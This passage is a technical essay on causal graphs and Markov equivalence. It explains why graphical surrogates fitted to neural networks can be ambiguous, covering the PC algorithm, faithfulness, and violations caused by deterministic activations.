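# Markov equivalence and the limits of graphical surrogates as explanations of neural networks

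## Neural networks as causal systems, and the graphs fitted to them

A graphical surrogate is a small graph of named variables and arrows that an analyst fits to a neural network and offers as an explanation of what causes what in it. For a network that scores loan applications, the graph might have four variables (income, postcode, years in work, score) and three or four arrows. Its main appeal is that a person can read it in a minute. Every arrow is a causal claim, but the evidence for it is often only a record of which values occurred together. Graphs with different arrows can imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. Statisticians call these graphs Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data alone is enough to tell them apart.

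This problem is an odd one to have with a neural network, because the network's connections are all recorded in a file. Economists and biologists infer causal graphs because they can't look up the causal structure of an economy or a cell.

### The network as a set of equations

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by weights fixed in training, sums them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the new list upwards. The numbers in these lists for a particular input are the activations, and one position in a list is a neuron. "Feature" is a looser term. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines it geometrically, as a subspace of the space of activations. In the simplest case the subspace is a single direction, a weighted mixture of many neurons. The paper leaves it to experiment whether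 the mixture means anything to people. Work on inputs also uses the word, usually as "input feature", for one column of the data, such as age or income.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network with two hidden layers as three equations:

H1 = f1(X)
H2 = f2(H1)
Y = f3(H2)

X is an input drawn at random from a chosen population, H1 and H2 are the activations of the hidden layers, and Y is the output. A set of equations like these, with one equation to determine each variable from its direct causes, is called a structural causal model (SCM). Pearl (2009) points out in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* that moving a term across the equals sign preserves the solutions but changes the causal meaning.

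This SCM is deterministic in the sense that the input X is the only source of randomness and determines every activation and the output. A chatbot that samples its next word adds one random step after the last equation, but the sampling probabilities are still a fixed function of the prompt. The model includes the distribution of inputs as well as the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, defines the system to explain as the network together with an input distribution. The distribution picks out the behaviour of interest, for instance by containing only arithmetic prompts or factual questions on one topic. Changing the distribution changes the correlations among the network's activations but not the arrows in the causal graph.

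The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left. Here that gives X → H1 → H2 → Y, which is the network's computation graph. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that its edges are arrows and no path along them returns to its starting point. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Network Attributions* that every feedforward network corresponds to an SCM of this kind, with arrows running from each layer to the next. Recurrent networks contain loops, because the hidden state at one time step feeds into the hidden state at the next. The result applies to them only after one unrolls the loop into a separate copy of the variables for each time step.

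Chattopadhyay and colleagues also show that substituting each equation into the next removes the hidden layers, leaving Y = f3(f2(f1(X))) and the single arrow X → Y. X is a direct cause of Y in this smaller graph and an indirect cause in the larger one, and both graphs are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that, in general, whether a cause is direct depends on the chosen set of variables.

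### Why anyone fits a smaller graph

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep network. The computation graph is exact and complete, but for most purposes it is useless as an explanation, if only because of its size. Two neighbouring layers of a thousand neurons each can have a million arrows between them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when Rumelhart and colleagues published the backpropagation training method in 1986, they could still inspect every weight and activation of their network. For some years after that, programs that automatically extracted rules from networks still worked, but eventually there were too many rules to read.

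A neuron need not stand for a concept such as income or toxicity. Mueller and colleagues note that many interpretable features lie along mixtures of neurons instead. Finding such a mixture requires an extra tool, for instance a classifier trained on the activations. The surrogate's variable must therefore be fitted before the graph's arrows can be drawn.

An outsider may not have the network's computation graph. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights and activations private, so an auditor who queries the model sees only inputs and outputs and faces all the usual difficulties of inferring causes from data.

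### Observing a value and setting it

Conditioning on H2 = h means selecting the inputs that produce this value and looking at Y among them, written P(Y | H2 = h). Intervening means forcing H2 to h whatever the input and letting the rest of the computation run as usual, written do(H2 = h). In the SCM, the intervention replaces the equation H2 = f2(H1) with H2 = h and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The output becomes f3(h), while H1 keeps the value the input gave it. Conditioning is not limited to downstream variables in this way, since learning that H2 = h also gives information about H1 and X.

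Experiments on networks use several versions of this operation. In Asiaee's terms, setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of units with a different formula is a soft one. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In a strictly layered network, patching the whole of H2 reproduces the other input's output, so the informative patches replace only part of a layer.

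*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives about the smallest example in which conditioning and intervening give different results. The function f(x1, x2) = x1 takes two binary inputs and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. Every record with X2 = 1 has X1 = 1, so the expected output given X2 = 1 is 1. But setting X2 to 1 by intervention leaves X1 equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output under do(X2 = 1) is 1/2, the same as under do(X2 = 0).

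The example was aimed at SHAP, a popular software package that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. SHAP averages the change each input makes to the expected output over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Its theory defined that expected output by conditioning on the revealed inputs. On the input (1, 1), the output is 1/2 above its average. The conditional version credits 1/4 to each input, including the second, which the function never uses, while the interventional version credits 1/2 to the first and nothing to the second. In practice, parts of the package used the interventional quantity, which Janzing and colleagues consider the correct one, but only as an approximation to the conditional quantity.

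Their argument relies on distinguishing the input X2, which is a number in a computer, from the property of a person or object that it records. Setting the number does not change the person or object. The inputs cause the output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, so computing their effect requires no knowledge of those relations. One fixes the chosen inputs and averages the output over the others as they naturally occur.

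*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead keeps the causal arrows among the input features in the graph and adds an arrow from each feature to the output. Suppose that X2 causes X1 in the world, so that setting X2 also sets X1. Then do(X2 = 1) gives an expected output of 1 in the enlarged graph, but 1/2 in the network alone. Both values are correct, the first for the network in its surroundings and the second for the network by itself, so anyone who draws an arrow from X2 to Y should say which effect it represents.

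### What a graph implies about data

Fitting a graph to data means inferring arrows from correlations, which requires a principle that connects the two. That principle is the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. A variable's descendants are those that can be reached from it by following arrows. In the three-equation network, Y is independent of X given H2, so someone who already knows H2 learns nothing more about the output from seeing the input.

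Pearl's standard example has more going on in it. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler each wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Under the Markov condition the joint probability of all five variables is a product with one factor per variable:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

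Turning the sprinkler on by hand deletes the factor P(sprinkler | season), fixes the sprinkler at "on" in the factor for wetness, and leaves the other factors unchanged. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but the person who switched it on cannot infer either from the fact that it is running.

The rule for reading off every independence that follows from a graph is d-separation. One takes each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether anything blocks it. What matters is the pattern at each variable along the way:

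- In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are dependent until one conditions on B. Rain makes the pavement slippery by wetting it, so once the wetness is known, rain is irrelevant to slipperiness.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds. Rain and sprinkler go with the season, and within a single season they are independent.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, it is the other way round. The path is blocked until one conditions on B or on a descendant of B, and doing so opens it. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, rain becomes more likely.

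People find the collider counterintuitive. Pearl's illustration is a graduate school that admits students for high grades or for musical talent. The two may be unrelated in the population at large, yet they are negatively correlated among admitted students, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for talent. Colliders also make it possible to infer causal direction from data. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* explains that a collider produces a different pattern of statistical dependence from a chain or a fork. Chains and forks produce the same pattern as each other, which makes them Markov equivalent.

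If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. The data may contain further independences that the graph does not guarantee. Faithfulness, as Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) define it in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, is the assumption that there are none. It rules out independences that come from a cancellation between two routes or from a deterministic relation. Without some such assumption, one could not infer a missing arrow from a missing correlation. The usual defence, which Pearl repeats, is that extra independences require precise tuning of the parameters, which is unlikely in practice. This is reasonable for a system such as rainfall, but less obviously so for a neural network, because training tunes its parameters and its equations contain no noise.

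Interpretability papers use "faithfulness" in a sense unrelated to the statistical assumption of the same name. Geiger and colleagues ask when a simple algorithm is a "faithful" interpretation of a network, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses "circuit faithfulness". Both uses refer to how closely a simplified description reproduces what the network does. Asiaee calls this fidelity, which is a better word. A high "faithfulness" score in an interpretability paper is not evidence that the statistical assumption holds.

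### Three claims a surrogate may carry

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone has questions about it. Its score is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer to q that e yields)

Here e is the explanation and D is a measure of the gap between two answers. An explanation with zero error on one set of questions can be badly wrong on another, yet authors often leave the choice of questions implicit.

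The weakest claim is that the surrogate predicts the network's output when the surrogate's variables take values that occur naturally. In the example of the two equal inputs, the rule Y = X2 does this without error. A stronger claim is that changing an input feature would change the output, and here the same rule fails. The rule gives an output of 0 under do(X2 = 0) and 1 under do(X2 = 1), while the function's average output is 1/2 in both cases.

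A surrogate may also be meant to show the steps by which the network computes its output, so that the intermediate variables in the graph correspond to something inside the network. A surrogate can correctly predict the effect of every change of input and still be wrong about these steps. The same position paper describes a toy network in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X. A network with a single internal node can compute the same function, and experiments on the input cannot distinguish the two networks without looking inside them.

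Joshi and colleagues draw related distinctions, using a chatbot's refusals as their example. If the activations at some layer predict whether the chatbot refuses a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not prove that the layer computes refusal, since something in an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but this does not identify *the* refusal mechanism.

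They rank counterfactual claims above these two. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether a given edit would have made the chatbot refuse a prompt it complied with. They regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the edit is a definite set of numbers, because the network is deterministic and one can rerun the prompt with the edit in place. It is fair when one can describe the edit only by a concept, such as "more honest", because then nobody knows which numbers to set. A claim about internal steps differs from a claim about a single case because it concerns a structure that is supposed to hold across prompts.

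### Where the arrows come from

According to Glymour and colleagues, an arrow X → Y means that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, forcing X to vary will make Y vary with it, but forcing Y to vary will not make X vary. An analyst can arrive at such a claim from statistical fit, known architecture or intervention, and two identical graphs may deserve very different degrees of trust depending on which method was used.

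When only recorded values are available, researchers usually fit a graph statistically. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either unconditionally or given some set of the others. If A – B – C remains with no line between A and C, and B was not in the set that made A and C independent, then B must be a collider, so the algorithm adds arrowheads pointing at B to both lines. It then adds further arrowheads where the opposite direction would create a collider for which there is no evidence. With enough data, the algorithm converges on the right answer if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and every common cause of the recorded variables was also recorded. Even the right answer may leave some lines without arrowheads. Other methods recover more directions by assuming a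 form for the equations and the noise in them, which is awkward when the system has no noise.

If a network's architecture is known, causal arrows can be drawn from it without any data. Within a single pass, a higher layer cannot affect a lower one, and the output cannot affect the input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take their arrows from this ordering. They say they aim to measure how strongly each input affects the output of a function they already have, not to discover causal direction. Arrows drawn this way need no faithfulness assumption, but the architecture shows only which arrows are possible, and in a fully connected network nearly every arrow from one layer to the next is possible. It gives no information about arrows between two inputs, or between two concepts that the network represents in the same layer. The ordering also weakens when a network runs repeatedly. In sequence prediction,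 each output becomes part of the next input, so outputs cause later inputs.

The remaining route is to set a variable, rerun the network and see what changes. In most sciences this is expensive or impossible, but in a network, as Geiger and colleagues stress, researchers can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". If the output changes, the variable influences it. This inference doesn't require assuming faithfulness or the absence of hidden common causes, because forcing a value cuts the variable off from whatever normally determines it. However, the intervention must set the same variable that the graph names as the cause, which is easy to ensure when that variable is a neuron but hard when it is a concept.

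Many graphs combine these methods. An analyst may use the order of the layers to set the direction of the arrows and correlations to decide which arrows to include, then test a few by intervention. The direction and existence of an arrow then need separate checks, because an arrow whose direction is fixed by the layer order may still have been included only because of a correlation.

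## What observational data can fix: Markov equivalence

An analyst who has only observational data can work out in advance which arrows the data could determine. A DAG's Markov equivalence class is the set of all DAGs that imply the same independences as it does. Comparing two DAGs' independences directly would mean checking every pair of variables for independence given every possible set of the others. Verma and Pearl (1990) proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that only the graphs need to be compared. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. A collider A → B ← C is unshielded if there is no arrow between A and C. Much of the literature calls the adjacencies the skeleton and the unshielded colliders v-structures.

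Adjacencies show up in the data because two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whatever one conditions on. The arrow is a path with no variable in the middle to block. If no arrow joins two variables a and b, conditioning on the direct causes of both blocks every path between them. A path that enters a or b through one of its direct causes is blocked at that cause. Any other path leaves both a and b along outgoing arrows, so it must contain a collider. For such a path to be open, each collider on it must be in the conditioning set or lead to a member of it, and so must lead to a or b. The collider nearest a is a descendant of a, so it cannot lead back to a without making a loop and would have to lead to b. By the same reasoning, the collider nearest b would have to lead to a. Then a and b would be ancestors of each other, which is again a loop.

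Unshielded colliders can also be identified from conditional independences. Suppose B is adjacent to both A and C, which are not adjacent to each other. Conditioning on some set of variables then makes A and C independent. By the rules of d-separation, every such set includes B if B is the middle of a chain or a fork, and none includes B if B is a collider.

It is harder to show that no other feature of a graph affects its independences. Verma and Pearl argue by induction that when two graphs share their adjacencies and unshielded colliders, every open path in one has a counterpart in the other. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026), which also credits the theorem to Frydenberg, proves that two DAGs with the same independences define the same set of joint distributions. So no statistic or sample size can distinguish equivalent graphs unless the analyst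 assumes something about the form of the equations.

### Three graphs with the same correlations

Take three Gaussian variables A, B and C, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Three different systems could have produced them:

- the chain A → B → C, with B = 0.8A + noise and C = 0.5B + noise;
- the reversed chain C → B → A, with B = 0.5C + noise and A = 0.8B + noise;
- the fork A ← B → C, with A = 0.8B + noise and C = 0.5B + noise.

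The noise terms are independent of each other and of the causes in their equations. Their variance is 0.36 in the equations with weight 0.8 and 0.75 in those with weight 0.5, which keeps every variable's variance at 1. In all three systems the correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between A and C. Means, variances and correlations determine a Gaussian distribution, so the three systems generate the same distribution of data.

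They respond differently to intervention. The entries below are expected values, which are all 0 when nobody intervenes.

| System | C under do(A = 1) | C under do(B = 1) | A under do(C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C → B → A | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A ← B → C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who merely observes that A = 1 should expect C to be 0.4 in every row. Verma and Pearl's description of equivalent models as "experimentally indistinguishable" is true only if an experiment means collecting more observations.

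The collider A → B ← C is not in this class, and data can rule it out. If B = 0.8A + 0.5C + noise, A and B still correlate at 0.8 and B and C at 0.5, but A and C are uncorrelated. Conditioning on B changes the correlation between A and C to about −0.77. In the chain and the fork, A and C have a correlation of 0.4, which vanishes given B.

The three equivalent graphs also share one causal implication. None has an arrow between A and C, so setting A has no effect on C when B is held at a fixed value. Ejaz, Pan and colleagues use this structure in a drug discovery example in *Neural Causal Models Under Markov Equivalence*. If the data show that every route from one protein to another passes through a third, a drug that controls the third makes a drug for the first redundant, whichever of the equivalent graphs is correct.

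### From independences to a partly directed graph

The PC algorithm applies the theorem directly. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes the algorithm in three steps, and Pearl's wet pavement example requires all three. Suppose the algorithm is given the exact set of independences among the example's five variables.

1. It draws a line between every pair, ten in all, and looks for independences. Without conditioning there are none, since even rain and sprinkler both go with the season. Conditioning on one variable removes four lines. Slipperiness is independent of season, rain and sprinkler given wetness, and rain is independent of sprinkler given season. Conditioning on two variables removes one more, because season and wetness are independent given rain and sprinkler. For each deleted line the algorithm stores the set that made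 the pair independent.
2. It looks for unshielded colliders among the five remaining lines. Rain and sprinkler are both adjacent to wetness and not to each other, and the set that separated them contained only the season. Wetness was not in it, so wetness is a collider, and both lines get arrowheads pointing at it. In every other such triple the middle variable was in the stored set, so there are no more colliders.
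3. It adds the arrowheads that follow from these. An arrow from slipperiness to wetness would make a new unshielded collider with rain, so the arrow must run from wetness to slipperiness. Further rules direct a line when the opposite direction would close a loop, or would force either a loop or a new collider elsewhere.

The edges between season and rain and between season and sprinkler remain undirected. The result is a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which represents the whole equivalence class. A directed edge points the same way in every member of the class, and an undirected edge points one way in some members and the other way in others. This class has three members. In the first, the season causes both rain and sprinkler. In the second, rain causes the season, which causes the sprinkler. In the third, the sprinkler causes the season, which causes rain. The two edges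 cannot both point into the season, because that would create another collider. The data cannot rule out the third graph, even though we know that sprinklers do not change the season.

Under faithfulness and causal sufficiency (the assumption that the analyst has left out no common cause of the recorded variables), PC recovers the CPDAG of the true graph from exact independences. The directed edges of that CPDAG have a causal meaning to the extent that these assumptions hold. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats Markov equivalence as a reason not to read any arrows in such graphs causally, which is sound advice for an arbitrary member of the class but too sweeping for the directed edges of a CPDAG.

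With a finite sample, the PC algorithm has to rely on statistical tests, and wrongly deleting one line changes which tests it runs next. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the expression levels of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, shuffling the order of the genes 25 times. Each run returned roughly 5,000 lines. About 1,500 of these appeared in every run, and about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs. They then modified the algorithm so that the order of the variables no longer matters. Errors from finite samples add to the limit set by Markov equivalence, which would remain even with infinite data.

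Other programs search for the graph with the best score. A popular choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log-likelihood at the best fit − (k/2) log n

Here k is the number of parameters and n the number of records. In the example of A, B and C, the chain, the reversed chain and the fork all have two weights and three noise variances. The chain's likelihood is P(A) P(B | A) P(C | B), which equals P(A, B) P(B, C) / P(B), and the likelihoods of the other two graphs reduce to the same expression. All three graphs therefore have the same likelihood and penalty in every sample. A score is score-equivalent if it gives all graphs in the same Markov equivalence class the same value. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) lists linear-Gaussian and multinomial models among those for which BIC is score-equivalent.

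Greedy Equivalence Search, the classic program that their paper improves on, searches over equivalence classes and returns a CPDAG. A program that returns a single DAG has to choose one member of the class, perhaps by the order of the columns in the file. Every arrow that would be undirected in the CPDAG then has an arbitrary direction, although it looks like the others. Readers of a published surrogate can recover the CPDAG themselves, because the drawing shows the adjacencies and unshielded colliders that determine it.

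### How much a class leaves open

A Markov equivalence class can be very large. If every pair of variables is adjacent, no collider is unshielded, and each ordering of the p variables gives a different member. The class then has p! members, or 3,628,800 for ten variables, and the direction of any edge cannot be determined from the data. The class of a chain without colliders has only p members, one for each choice of the variable at which the arrows start.

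Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted every Markov equivalence class of DAGs with up to ten variables. At ten variables, the average class had 3.7 members, and 27.5% of classes had only one. In those classes, independences alone would fix every arrow. That percentage counts all classes equally, whatever their size. There are about 0.27 classes per DAG, so only about 7% of ten-variable DAGs are alone in their class.

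The low average also depends on giving every DAG equal weight, and most DAGs are dense. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) shows that for sparse graphs with a constant average number of neighbours, the size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. The proof uses Chickering's rule that reversing an arrow v → w keeps the graph in its class exactly when v and w have the same direct causes, apart from v itself. A sparse graph has many arrows from a variable with no causes to a variable with no other cause. If k of these arrows have no variables in common, each can be reversed independently, so the class has at least 2^k members.

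Surrogates are sparse by design so that people can read them. They are also small, and for a six-node graph, counting the members of the Markov equivalence class makes more sense than citing an asymptotic result. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs* (2020) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for counting them. Publishers could report the size of the class next to a surrogate with almost no extra work.

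Even when an equivalence class contains many graphs, they may all imply the same value for the effect of interest. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, propose calculating the effect in every graph and reporting the whole set. For Gaussian variables, the effect of X on Y in a given DAG is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the direct causes of X in that DAG. If Y is one of those causes, the effect is zero.

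In the chain A → B → C, A has no causes, so regressing C on A alone gives the effect of A on C, which is 0.4. In the reversed chain and the fork, B is a cause of A, so the regression includes B as well and the effect is 0. The smallest absolute value among the three graphs is a lower bound on the size of the true effect. Here it is 0, so the data do not establish that A affects C. In the wet pavement example, by contrast, rain and sprinkler are the direct causes of wetness in all three members of the class. The effect of wetness on slipperiness is therefore the same in each, even though the data do not determine what causes the season.

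Choosing the right variables for the regression matters even when the graph is known. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, X2 causes X1 and X3 with weight 0.8 each, and the outcome is Y = −X1 + 2X2 − X3 + noise. A regression of Y on all three gives X2 the largest coefficient, 2. But raising X2 by 1 also raises X1 and X3 by 0.8 each, so Y rises by only 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest of the three effects in absolute value. The coefficient of 2 is the effect of raising X2 by 1 while holding X1 and X3 fixed.

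Only the direct causes of X enter the calculation, so we don't need to list the whole class. Maathuis and colleagues try every combination of directions for the undirected edges at X and discard those that would create a new unshielded collider at X. They prove that this yields the same distinct values as the full list.

Biologists have compared the resulting rankings with experiments that knock out single genes in yeast. One published ranking of gene pairs by their lower bounds did significantly better than chance. But the bounds depend on the accuracy of the CPDAG, and when Colombo and Maathuis repeated the analysis with the columns shuffled, some rankings were much better than the published one and others were no better than guessing.

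The method assumes Gaussian variables, faithfulness and causal sufficiency. Ejaz, Pan and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and work with discrete variables and equations of any form. They train a neural model to reproduce the data, first with the lowest effect the CPDAG allows and then with the highest, and report the interval between the two. Causal foundation models, which train on large numbers of synthetic causal systems, face the same ambiguity. In *CIDER-FM*, Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) point out that when several systems fit the observations, a model that averages over them may give a spread-out or multi-peaked prediction. They address this by adding data from interventions, which can split an equivalence class into smaller ones.

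### What the order of the layers adds

A causal order, such as that of a network's layers, settles the direction of each arrow and also gives a way to find the arrows. For each variable in order, one finds a smallest set of earlier variables given which it is independent of all the other earlier ones. The variables in this set become its direct causes in the graph. The resulting graph is minimal in that all the independences it implies hold in the data, and removing any arrow would make it imply an independence that does not hold.

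Gao and Aragam (2021), in *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search*, explain that a given order leads to only one such graph if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If the order is also causally correct and the analyst has recorded all direct causes, then even without faithfulness this graph is the true one, except that it omits any arrow that makes no difference to the distribution.

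In the three-variable example, the graph depends on the order of the variables. The order A, B, C yields the chain, C, B, A yields the reversed chain, and either order that begins with B yields the fork. The order A, C, B yields a graph with three arrows. The recipe first draws A → C, because the two correlate at 0.4, and then adds arrows from A and C to B, because B depends on both. This graph fits the data perfectly, and removing any arrow would spoil the fit, but A has no direct effect on C in any of the three systems that could have produced the data.

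*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example that shows why strict positivity is needed. A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. B is A plus a little noise, never enough to change its sign. X is 10 plus noise when B is positive and 0 plus noise when B is negative. Since A and B always have the same sign, and X depends only on that sign and noise, either variable alone predicts X as well as both together. With the order A, B, X, the recipe can therefore make either A or B the only direct cause of X, and both graphs are minimal. Strict positivity also fails when some variables are exact functions of others, as a network's activations are.

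The order of the layers is in any case only a partial order, since it does not rank the variables within a layer. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, study this situation for two layers, with genetics in mind. Every arrow between the layers must point from the earlier to the later one, but the obvious ways of finding out which arrows exist can go wrong:

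- Testing each later variable against each earlier one, given the rest of the earlier layer, produces a false arrow X1 → Y2 when the truth is X1 → Y1 → Y2.
- Conditioning on the rest of the later layer as well produces a false arrow X1 → Y2 when the truth is X1 → Y1 ← Y2, because Y1 is a collider.

Both errors disappear if there are no arrows within the later layer. Neurons in one layer of a feedforward network meet this condition, because none of them feeds another. The condition no longer holds if an analyst treats several layers as one.

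Many of the variables people want in a surrogate have no order among themselves. An arrow between two inputs, such as postcode and income, is a claim about loan applicants, and observational data on applicants can determine its direction only if that direction is the same in every Markov-equivalent graph.

Two features in the same layer are a different case because neither is computed from the other. An arrow between them in either direction would misdescribe a single pass through the network. They are correlated because both depend on the layers below. If the surrogate leaves those layers out, PC will usually keep an edge between them and may well put an arrowhead on it.

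Other variables have no definite place in the network. A concept such as politeness may be readable from many layers. Scores for the tone, length and accuracy of a chatbot's answers come from reading the finished text, and nothing in the architecture puts tone before accuracy. An analyst who fits a graph to such scores, much like an economist with a table of national statistics, doesn't know the causal order of the variables in advance.

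### Escapes that rely on noise

Markov equivalence limits what one can learn from observational data when the equations may take any form. If the analyst restricts their form, the data can contain further evidence of causal direction. LiNGAM (the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus non-Gaussian noise. Additive-noise models allow nonlinear functions of the causes but still treat the noise as an added term. Peters explains that under suitable conditions both approaches identify the whole DAG without assuming faithfulness.

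Suppose, for example, that X and N are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and that Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2 and the residual X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2, which is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. When Y = 2, both X and N must be 1, so the residual must be 0, but when Y = 0 the residual can be anything between −1 and 1. Only the true direction leaves an independent residual. If X and N were Gaussian with equal variances, X − N and X + N would be independent, so the residual would be independent in both directions. This is why residuals gave no clue to direction in the example with correlations 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

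All these methods require the variables' noise terms to be independent of one another. A neural network's internal equations have no noise terms. If the analyst records all of a neuron's inputs and models the neuron correctly, the residual is exactly zero and there is nothing to test. If the analyst records only some of the inputs, the residual is whatever the unrecorded neurons contributed.

Suppose B = A + A′, where A and A′ are neurons in the layer below and only A is recorded. A′ then acts as the noise term. But A and A′ are functions of the same input, so if both respond to prompt length, A′ varies with A. The residual can then fail the independence test in the true direction, from A to B, and the method may reject both directions or prefer the wrong one. This possibility follows from the methods' assumptions, but experiments would be needed to show how often it produces wrong arrows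 in trained networks.

The inputs do vary at random, and the methods may be reasonable for a graph of the input features alone, but the arrows in that graph describe the world that produced the data, not the network. A chatbot's random sampling of words does not help much, because it selects an item from a list rather than adding noise to a number. An analyst with access to the activations could inject independent noise into them to create the conditions these methods assume. But injecting noise is already an intervention, and an analyst who can do that can also set the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes.

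## Why trained networks can violate faithfulness

The PC algorithm deletes the line between two variables whenever it finds an independence between them, which is safe only under faithfulness. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) fits causal graphs to the outputs of image classifiers and notes that such methods usually need some version of faithfulness. A network violates faithfulness whenever one recorded variable is an exact function of others. It can also violate faithfulness, or come close, when two routes between variables have opposite effects.

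### Variables that copy one another

Suppose a neuron H copies an input X exactly, and Y = H + U, where U is independent of X and represents all other influences on Y. The true graph is X → H → Y. If X and U both have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has a correlation of 0.71 with both X and H.

The graph implies that X and Y are independent given H. But H and Y are also independent given X, because X determines H, so fixing X makes H constant, and a constant is independent of every variable. PC detects both independences and deletes both of Y's edges. It returns a graph in which X is joined to H and Y is isolated, even though its first round of tests found Y strongly correlated with both. Comparing this graph with the table of correlations would at least expose the mistake.

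*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure in a chain where the middle variable is any function of the first, so H need not be a perfect copy. In the three-equation network X → H1 → H2 → Y, H1, H2 and Y are constant given X, and H2 and Y are also constant given H1. The order-independent version of PC therefore removes every edge except possibly the one between X and H1.

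In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) encountered the problem in US census data. They used five variables for 3,000 people: age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted income (annual income multiplied by a constant). The PC algorithm connected the two income variables to each other and to nothing else.

Knowing the order of the layers does not solve this. As in the example from Peters in the previous section, the two earlier variables, X and H, predict Y equally well, so the order-based recipe can return either X → H → Y or H ← X → Y. No amount of data can separate the two graphs by fit. But the intervention do(H = 1) raises the expected value of Y to 1 in the first graph, which is the true one, and leaves it at 0 in the second.

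A function of X that loses information is easier to place in a causal graph than an exact copy of X. If H were only the sign of X, the graph H ← X → Y could reproduce the data only if Y happened to depend on nothing about X but its sign. An analyst who distrusts such coincidences would choose X → H → Y. With an exact copy, there is no such clue. The architecture of large language models makes copies likely because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, that it passes on. If a layer adds nothing in some direction, a feature in that direction reaches the next layer unchanged.

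### What one can recover when variables have no noise

Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to capture the extra independences to expect from noise-free variables. Under their rule, conditioning on a set Z also blocks a path if Z determines any variable on it, including its endpoints. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, call this ID-separation, and later authors call it D-separation with a capital D. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) builds the set of determined variables by starting with Z and repeatedly adding variables determined by those already in the set. In the copy example, X determines H, so conditioning on X blocks the path from H to Y.

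*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (1991) reaches the same conclusion by redrawing the graph. If H is not in the conditioning set, the method replaces the arrow from H to Y with an arrow from X to Y, then applies ordinary d-separation to the new graph.

The extended rule is complete in that it finds every independence that follows from the graph and a list of the noise-free variables. It does not find independences that depend on the particular function. For example, if H is a copy of X, then H also determines X because copying is invertible, but this does not follow from the graph.

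The rule also takes the graph as given. To infer a graph from data, Li and colleagues look for the one with the fewest arrows that still satisfies the Markov condition. They assume that the true graph's equivalence class is the only one with so few arrows, and that the data contain no extra independences apart from those due to determinism. Their program works in three phases:

1. It finds the minimal deterministic clusters, such as height, weight and body mass index, where any two values fix the third.
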